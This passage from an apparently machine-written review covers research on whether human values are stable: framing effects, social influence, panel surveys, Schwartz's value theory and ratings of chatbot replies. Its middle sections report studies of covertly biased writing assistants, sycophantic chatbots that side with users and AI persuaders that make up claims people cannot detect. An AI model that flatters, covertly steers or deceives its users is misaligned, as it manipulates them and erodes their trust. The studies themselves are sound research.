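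Some critics doubt that the two versions mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option better than it seems. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the wording was changed to "exactly 200". But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had tried the same change in 2013 and still found a strong effect. Ambiguity may explain some of the difference between the groups, but probably not all of it.

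### Mistakes about stable values, or preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people construct preferences, forming them while choosing or being asked instead of retrieving them from memory. Defenders of stable values reply that the experiments reveal errors. They think someone who gives different answers to the two disease questions has a settled attitude to risking lives, but one of the wordings misled her about what that attitude implied. Plott later called a version of this view the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are.

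A single experiment comparing two wordings can't settle the matter, because both sides expect the answers to differ. They disagree about what would happen once people saw both wordings and reconsidered. To test this, researchers could give half their participants the "lives saved" version first and the other half the "deaths" version, then show everyone both versions, explain that the options are identical, and let people reconsider for as long as they like. If the original answers were errors about a stable value, the wording people saw first should stop mattering. Both groups might end with 50% choosing the certain option, and each person's final answer should predict their choice a month later in a third wording. If people construct the preference, the first wording should still affect their final answers, so that perhaps 60% of one group and 35% of the other choose the certain option.

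The researchers would also have to vary how they help people reconsider, since a persuasive explanation could push both groups to the same answer. If several methods led to the same answer, a developer would have a definite target, even if a psychologist still called that answer constructed. If the answer kept depending on the method, it would be hard to say what role the supposed stable value played in producing it.

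The existing evidence is mixed. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who had answered both disease questions within a few minutes were often puzzled that their answers conflicted. Even after rereading the questions, they still wanted to avoid risk when outcomes were described as lives saved, take risks when they were described as lives lost, and be consistent. This looks more like being drawn to two conflicting answers than like holding one value and making a mistake. Someone who thinks values are fixed could compare the conflict to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows the lines are the same length. But we can check the lines with a ruler, and we have no similar way to check how much risk to take with 600 lives.

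Preference reversals look more like mistakes. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4, leaving her with neither bet and a dollar less. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded with people in this way, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. On its own, this shows only that people dislike losing money through inconsistency, which they could avoid by changing either their choice or their prices. In *Rationality Spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) reported that people mostly kept their original choice and lowered their price for the long shot, which suggests that the price had been the mistake.

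People may well have stable preferences about some things and construct their preferences about others. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on a related effect, in which people come to like an option more because they chose it. This happens most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, which fits the example of the moderator who has firm views on slurs but none on a comedian who mocks his own minority. The paper also cites evidence that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they judge risk, so even a perfectly worded question may get a different answer when the person is hungry or aroused.

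### Seeing what other people choose

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) built an online music market for *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. They randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

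Different songs succeeded in different worlds, whereas independent tastes should have produced much the same hits in all eight. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among the people who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also became more dominant than they were among people who chose alone. The effects grew when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

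Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from this experiment in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that download counts strongly affected which songs people tried, but had little effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Most listeners may therefore have had stable tastes and applied them to whichever songs the counts led them to try, although the experiment is often taken as proof that other people change our tastes. The result is nearly as much of a problem for a recommender system, because the downloads it learns from would still reflect which songs happened to do well early on.

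In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of false popularity by reversing song rankings partway through the experiment, so that new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, though the very best gradually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which is hard to explain if they simply came to like whatever seemed popular.

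Learning what other people think can also affect moral and political behaviour. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of the men underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the true figure, then offered every man a place for his wife on a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% signed up, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. Since most of the men already approved of women working, the information mainly changed what they thought they could do without disapproval.

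Personal opinions seem harder to shift outside the laboratory. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) studied the United States Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalise same-sex marriage. In an experiment before the ruling, people who were led to expect a favourable decision perceived more public support for gay marriage and became more supportive themselves. But when the researchers followed 1,063 people through the actual ruling, only their perceptions of public opinion changed. This survey had no control group, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, but the contrast is still a reason for caution about attitudes that researchers measure minutes after changing someone's view of the norm.

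### Writing assistants with built-in opinions

AI systems can influence people's views without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI help. The others had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to favour one side.

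People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected answers to a survey that participants completed afterwards without help, so the effect probably wasn't only due to accepting a suggestion being easier than typing. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effects on survey answers were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one).

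New arguments probably don't explain all of this. If the suggestions had gradually convinced people, their posts should have drifted towards the assistant's side, but the posts already differed in the first sentence. Few people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Even among those whose own views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said so. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

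Some of the same researchers tested this more carefully in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and her co-authors ran with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those who used a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less, so seeing the suggestions while writing seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

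The 2023 study had measured opinions only at the end, so in the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers also recorded views on subjects such as the death penalty weeks before the writing task. This let them see that individuals had changed their views. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it immediately afterwards made no difference. However, the researchers measured only short-term effects. Both teams also made their assistants deliberately one-sided, so their results don't measure how much ordinary assistants influence people.

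### Chatbots that flatter

A chatbot can also affect people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began with 2,000 posts about personal disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading AI models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

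In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic, affirming what they had done, rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot wasn't. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The paper published in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same overall pattern. People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, so training on such ratings would reward sycophancy, as the formal models of influence predict.

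Repeated conversations might have stronger effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer on a seven-point scale to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70, d = 0.20), but spent as much time with other people.

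The influence showed little sign of building up over three weeks of flattery. The flattered group felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But their mood and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly, and they did not become less humble about their opinions.

The best evidence against the worry about flattery comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after discussing the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the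 choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas reinforcing their views should have widened it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

Flattery did have some effect. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it no longer brought people's choices closer together, though it didn't push them measurably further apart than when people decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

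These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, which isolates the effect of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, which measures the combined effect of flattery and information. The topics also differ. A chatbot can supply facts relevant to a stock forecast, but its only source on a user's quarrel with her sister is the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and others on four divisive political issues, in which standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, but chatbots explicitly told to flatter or challenge people sometimes did.

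### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest effects come from AI systems that researchers instruct to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

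The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for another round after practising against the AI system that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

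| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can produce. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far attitudes moved, but the accuracy of the claims hardly mattered. People were almost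 entirely unable to tell when a persuader had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. AI systems raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, so the influence extended to real choices, though only small sums were at stake.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 responded. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had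 also disappeared after four and a half months. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but the result held when they accounted for people who didn't respond.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller study, reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements grew over time instead of fading. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot that was trying to change their judgements and four with one that wasn't. The persuading chatbot moved their ratings in the intended direction, with effect sizes (d) between 0.7 and 1.6, and the effects were larger two weeks later. With so few participants, these figures are very uncertain, and it would be surprising if the effects of a short chat grew for moral judgements but faded for political attitudes. Despite its title, the study measured ratings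 of particular scenarios rather than moral values in general, and the change didn't extend to how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoers.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

A person's opinion of a policy can change because her values change or because her beliefs do. Suppose a woman opposes a new housing scheme because she thinks it will raise rents for poor families. An AI system tells her that similar schemes have lowered rents, and she changes her mind, though she cares about poor families as much as before. If the claim was false, she now supports a scheme that conflicts with her own values.

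Factual claims were important in Hackenburg and colleagues' results, which suggests that much AI persuasion works this way. But they asked people only whether they agreed with the policies, so their results can't confirm it. Researchers could test this better by asking people to rank the underlying goals, such as low rents and quiet neighbourhoods, before and after the conversation, and then telling them which of the AI system's claims were false. If the woman's ranking had stayed the same and she went back to opposing the scheme, only her beliefs had changed. If she went on supporting it, and now ranked its other benefits above low rents, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in values. Debriefing failed in the autocomplete study, which hints that some influence survives correction, but the researchers there told participants that the assistant was biased, not that any particular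 claim was false.

The other major unknown is whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A shift of 1.9 points that remains several months after one conversation matters little to one person. Ten such conversations would leave a shift of 19 points if the effects added up, but nobody has shown that they do. Three weeks of flattering conversations produced only small effects, though the chatbots in that study weren't arguing for anything. Daily users of an assistant also choose their own topics and hear from friends, newspapers and rival assistants between conversations. This could weaken the assistant's influence, or strengthen it if those sources have the same bias.

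## Surveys that follow people's values over years

The experiments on wording, social influence and chatbots mostly measured people within an hour. Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions every few years, so they show how much answers change as people encounter the arguments, advertising and new friends of ordinary life. These surveys provide the strongest evidence that values are fairly stable.

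### Schwartz's circle

Much of this research uses a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. He asked people in many countries to rate 56 values, such as freedom, authority and national security, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. He sorted the values into ten types and arranged the types in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides.

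| Group | Types of value | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people one knows) | Self-enhancement |

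The tenth type, hedonism, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

The circle summarises correlations between values. People who give power more weight than average tend to give universalism less, so a statistical method called smallest space analysis places the two far apart on a flat map. Schwartz attributes this to the fact that pursuing one value often gets in the way of pursuing the other. For example, a manager who wants to dominate her department will find it hard to treat everyone in it as an equal.

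Some of the opposition between values comes from the scoring. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from her answers. Her scores then add up to zero, so if one rises, at least one other has to fall. This builds some conflict into the data, but it doesn't determine which values conflict with which.

A person's values are therefore not independent of one another, even if they never change. They could be linked in this way without depending on the wording of a question, on other people or on an AI system, which are the kinds of dependence that critics of alignment methods have in mind. The links still matter for a system that learns about her, because if she starts to care more about security, the system should predict that she will care less about novelty. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies that support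 this prediction, with conflicting values moving in opposite directions and compatible ones moving together.

Schwartz also takes a side in the philosophical dispute by how he defines a value. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, quote him as defining it as a belief about desirable goals or conduct that "transcends specific situations". Arzberger and colleagues argue that values get their content from situations, so they would reject that definition regardless of the survey data.

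### Stable rankings and stable averages

Values can be stable in more than one sense. Suppose three people rate the importance of security from 1 to 6, then rate it again four years later. The last two columns show two possible outcomes.

| Person | First survey | Later, if everyone moves up | Later, if people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 |
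| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If everyone moves up, the average changes but Carla still cares most about security and Ana least. Researchers call this rank-order stability and measure it by correlating the two sets of answers, which here gives 1. If Ana and Carla swap answers, the average stays at 3 even though two of the three people have changed a lot.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) measured both kinds of stability in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*. They gave 270 people, aged 20 to 28, the same questionnaire three times at four-year intervals. The correlations for the ten types of value averaged 0.69 between the first and second surveys and 0.77 between the second and third. Squaring these figures shows that people's earlier answers accounted for about 48% of the variation between them four years later in the first interval and 59% in the second.

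These figures probably understate how stable the values were, because no questionnaire is perfectly reliable. If the same people's answers a week apart correlated at only 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.69 over four years would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.86.

The averages changed more than one might expect from the rankings. Conservation, self-transcendence and power became more important to the group, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed level. Power and self-transcendence are opposites on the circle, but their averages can both rise, because the circle predicts only that the people whose concern for power grows most will tend to be those whose self-transcendence grows least. The changes in individuals' scores fit the circle.

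An assistant that serves one person depends on a third kind of stability, which is how well the order of that person's priorities holds over time. For three-quarters of the respondents, the correlation between their earlier and later priorities was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The remaining quarter had lower correlations, so a four-year-old record would have been a poor guide to what mattered most to many of them.

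Younger people's average values also change. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* followed 382 pupils for two years from the age of 10, and found that self-enhancement and openness to change became more important to them. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 465 pupils four times between the ages of 15 and 18, and found that dominance over others and concern for nature became more important on average.

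### Settled dispositions or continuing revision

A correlation between two surveys can't show whether a change lasts. A woman who answers differently the second time may have changed her mind for good, or she may have been in a bad mood. Researchers need to survey her at least three times to tell which.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how a person's survey answers change over time. In the active updating model, she revises her previous answer in response to what has happened since, and the revised answer becomes her new starting point. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline, and events may push her away from it for a while, but she drifts back.

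The models make different predictions about a third survey. Suppose she rates her trust in other people at 7 out of 10 in the first survey and 3 in the second. If she is updating, the best guess for the third survey is 3, and her first answer adds nothing. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good clues to her baseline, so the best guess is 5. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

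predicted third answer = α + β(φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer)

Here α is a constant, and β measures how well the first two answers predict the third. The important number is φ, the weight on the second answer relative to the first. It equals 0.5 if everyone has settled dispositions and rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

They estimated φ for 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each panel of American adults three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, they found no evidence of updating.

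One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary, about half, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

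That estimate is probably about half the true figure. Everyone who had changed for good would keep their new answer, but the calculation had already assumed that half of them would do so by chance. So an excess of 18 implies about 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey put lasting change below 1% for most questions and below 5% for all. Even if we double those figures, few people changed their minds for good.

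The equation cannot detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs it. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different method that could allow for such shifts. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and updating in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars or keep a gun at home.

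People whose views are "settled" can still answer differently from one survey to the next. Some answers varied a lot, but around a stable baseline. Developers assume much the same stability when they ignore the dates of raters' comparisons. If a user's baseline is stable, the average of her old and new answers will predict her next answer better than her newest answer alone. A stable baseline also fits the finding that most of the effect of AI persuasion on political attitudes wore off within months.

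However, most of the questions were about opinions and habits, which depend on beliefs and circumstances as well as values. Even rare changes also add up over time. If 2% of adults changed their minds for good in every two-year period, and everyone was equally likely to do so, about a third would have changed at least once after 40 years.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running panels and found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, though these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) analyzed 610 questions from seven surveys across five countries and similarly found that change within individuals was common but didn't explain much of the systematic variation in the answers. What an assistant learns about a user's values should therefore stay fairly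 accurate for a few years, but it is less reliable after decades.

### Early formation, generations and events

Stable values may still have been shaped largely by people's surroundings. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. *Constructive Alignment* cites large international surveys that link differences in values between generations to economic security and stable institutions.

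Generational replacement can shift public opinion even if no adult changes their mind. Suppose 30% of people born before 1960 support a policy, compared with 70% of those born later. Overall support is 40% when the older group makes up three-quarters of adults, and 60% when it makes up a quarter.

Kiley and Vaisey's results partly support this account. More than half of the questions about gender, family and race showed no updating, which suggests that most people had settled views on these subjects by 18, the youngest age in the survey. Only people aged 30 or under showed evidence of updating on whether most people can be trusted and on whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. But age made a consistent difference to only 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating, and on eight of those, older people updated more.

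Major public events can change the views of settled adults. Between 2006 and 2014, leading American politicians, including President Obama, came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change within individuals. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to generational replacement. Two similar national trends can therefore have different causes, which researchers can distinguish only by surveying the same people repeatedly.

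People can also seem to change their minds when what the question refers to has changed. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ of any question, but only the panel during which Obama replaced George W. Bush as president showed strong evidence of lasting change. Respondents were judging a different government, possibly by the same standards as before.

Migration is a stronger test because it changes nearly everything around a person. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues questioned Ingrian Finns before and after they moved from Russia to Finland. In 2011 they reported that the migrants' values had changed after the move, but in 2013 they reported that those values had rebounded two to three years after migration. A new environment can evidently change people's values, but the first measurements after a move may overstate the lasting change.

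International surveys have recorded larger changes over longer periods. *World Value Drift*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises a study of 40 questions that the World Values Survey put to 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries grew further apart, with variation between them increasing by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Western countries became more accepting of individual freedom on such questions, while answers in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Rising wealth went with this change in the West but not in most other places, so economic security can't be the whole explanation.

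Most countries in the World Values Survey question a new sample each time, so these figures can't separate people changing their minds from younger generations replacing older ones. Newer data will help. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026, and the first country in the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began interviews in December 2025. Mark Boukes, who runs the Dutch part of the World Values Survey, has included a panel so that researchers can compare the same people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

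The long panels also don't show how stable people's attitudes will be once they use AI assistants every day. Vaisey and Kiley's data end in 2014, years before daily chatbot use became common, and part of the stability they found may have come from stable surroundings. They warn that people with settled attitudes may still change permanently if their circumstances change. Their results are still a useful baseline because they show how steady Americans' attitudes were without such assistants.

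### What the answers leave out

Values probably look stable in these surveys partly because the questions are worded abstractly. Osman and d'Inverno describe an app for a group whose members help one another, where fairness might mean not asking for more help than you give. In a second group, volunteers support older people who mostly can't volunteer in return, so fairness would have to mean dividing the work equally among the volunteers. Someone who moved from the first group to the second could keep giving fairness the same rating while applying it quite differently.

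These surveys therefore test only part of the case for situated values. Schwartz's questionnaires mainly measure how people rank their values, and a stable ranking doesn't show that people's interpretation of those values is also stable.

Broad categories can also hide changes that cancel out. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study led by Andrés Gvirtz of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Within the category of conformity, older people cared more than younger people about respect but less about behaving properly. Four broad groups of values explained about 4% of the variation in people's ages, while 20 specific questions explained about 12%. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show whether individuals changed as they got older or the generations had always differed.

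All these surveys rely on self-reports, so a consistent reporting error looks the same as a settled disposition. Someone who always exaggerates how much they care about others will appear to have very stable benevolence. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that their estimate of a person's baseline combines the person's disposition with any such bias.

Comparisons between countries are also difficult because people may understand the same word differently. A Russian review titled *World Values Survey* lists this as one obstacle to comparing the survey's results across cultures. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point for AI, but warn that it may overstate how universal values are and that its values are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour.

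### Scoring conflict by distance on the map

Some engineers nevertheless use Schwartz's map to look for conflicts between stakeholders. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) presents a framework for designing systems that monitor people, such as robots that track workers to avoid hitting them. Engineers first write each requirement in a restricted form of English and list everyone it affects. Each stakeholder then picks one of the 56 values and explains the choice in a sentence. The software measures the straight-line distance on the map between each pair of chosen values and rescales it to between 0 (no conflict) and 1 (the greatest possible conflict).

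In their example, a factory wants to track workers by GPS in dangerous areas. The worker chooses freedom because he doesn't want the system to identify him. The manager chooses authority because she wants to find out who was responsible if there is an accident. The product owner chooses health to protect the workers. The worker and the manager get a score of 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner get about 0.27.

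Pfister and colleagues intend the scores only to help engineers decide what to discuss first. They call the method a naive baseline and warn that a low score doesn't rule out conflict. They worked from the distances on Schwartz's map because they didn't have his underlying data. Sixteen of the 17 people they surveyed thought the tool could be useful, but nobody has tested whether high scores predict real disputes.

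The central weakness is that the map describes how values tend to go together within a person, while the score is meant to measure disputes between people. Two people can hold the same value and still disagree. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory that one person defends because it brings the community jobs and another opposes because it damages the community's environment. If both chose the same value from the list, their score would be 0.

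The score also doesn't measure how strongly people feel or how much power they have. A worker who mildly dislikes tracking gets the same 0.55 as one who would resign over it. Pfister and colleagues expect engineers to collect the values in workshops with stakeholders, where a worker might not want to choose freedom in front of the manager who could fire him.

Averaging can further hide a conflict. The tool colours each requirement a deeper red as its average score rises. If a second manager joined the worker and the first manager and also chose authority, the worker would score 0.55 with each manager, and the two managers would score 0 with each other. The average would fall from 0.55 to 0.37, so the requirement would look less contentious even though the worker now had two opponents.

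The calculation also leaves out the requirement itself. Suppose the engineers redesign the system to record locations without names and reveal a worker's identity only after an accident. That might satisfy both the worker and the manager. But if the worker still chose freedom and the manager still chose authority, their score would remain 0.55.

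## Field studies of feedback, everyday use and group deliberation

Values surveys measure how much people care in general about things such as freedom or security. Other studies have recorded how people rate replies from real chatbots, what they do when an assistant disappoints them, and whether their views converge when they discuss a policy with people who disagree. Most of these studies followed each person for a few weeks at most, so they provide more evidence about whether values are independent than about whether they are stable.

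### Ratings of chatbot replies

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about any topic they chose, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's profile.

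The survey asked how important it was for an AI system to be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite reply. The two ratings correlated only weakly, as we would expect if preferences depend on how and where someone asks. But nearly everyone had rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly in the survey, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100, and the ratings after conversations were even closer to the top. When people barely differ on a scale, small errors outweigh the differences between them, so the correlation can be weak even if each person's priorities are stable. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the conversation, the model or the design of the task may have affected the later ratings.

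What people wrote about depended significantly on the type of conversation they were told to hold. Gender, age, religion, ethnicity and birthplace predicted some topics, but people from a wide mix of backgrounds wrote about every topic. Because participants chose their own topics, two people rarely rated the same reply, so a difference between their scores could come from the people or from what they were discussing.

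In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by drawing everyone's material from one pool of 1,761 prompts and replies, all related to gender. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five each. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a type of regression that normally estimates odds, so the differences are probably smaller than the percentages suggest. For example, if half of women would call a reply toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that 45% of men would.

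The traits that predicted people's ratings also depended on the question. Gender predicted ratings of toxicity and stereotyping, while politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of sensitivity and emotional awareness. Only age predicted ratings of helpfulness.

People within each group disagreed a good deal about toxicity. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, and found values from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Group membership therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Some of it may be carelessness, which can't be separated from real disagreement here because nobody rated the same reply twice.

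The paper also reports that raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, counting any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. If three raters hold exactly the same view, and each picks the point that matches it 60% of the time and each adjacent point 20% of the time, their ratings will still differ 77% of the time. The 85% figure is therefore poor evidence of conflicting values.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic replies than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black participants'. The differences were between three and five percentage points.

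These scores don't show that one group's model is better, because another AI system, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the replies by a single standard of emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Black participants might still prefer the model trained on their own ratings despite its lower score. Asking members of each group to compare the models would be a better test.

The researchers also varied how they combined the ratings when people disagreed about a reply.

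| Method of combining ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging also hides who dissented, and it worked about as well as keeping every rating, which complicates their conclusion. Averaging may have worked because it preserves some of the strength of people's judgments. The poor result for unanimous replies is easier to explain, because that method discards most of the data.

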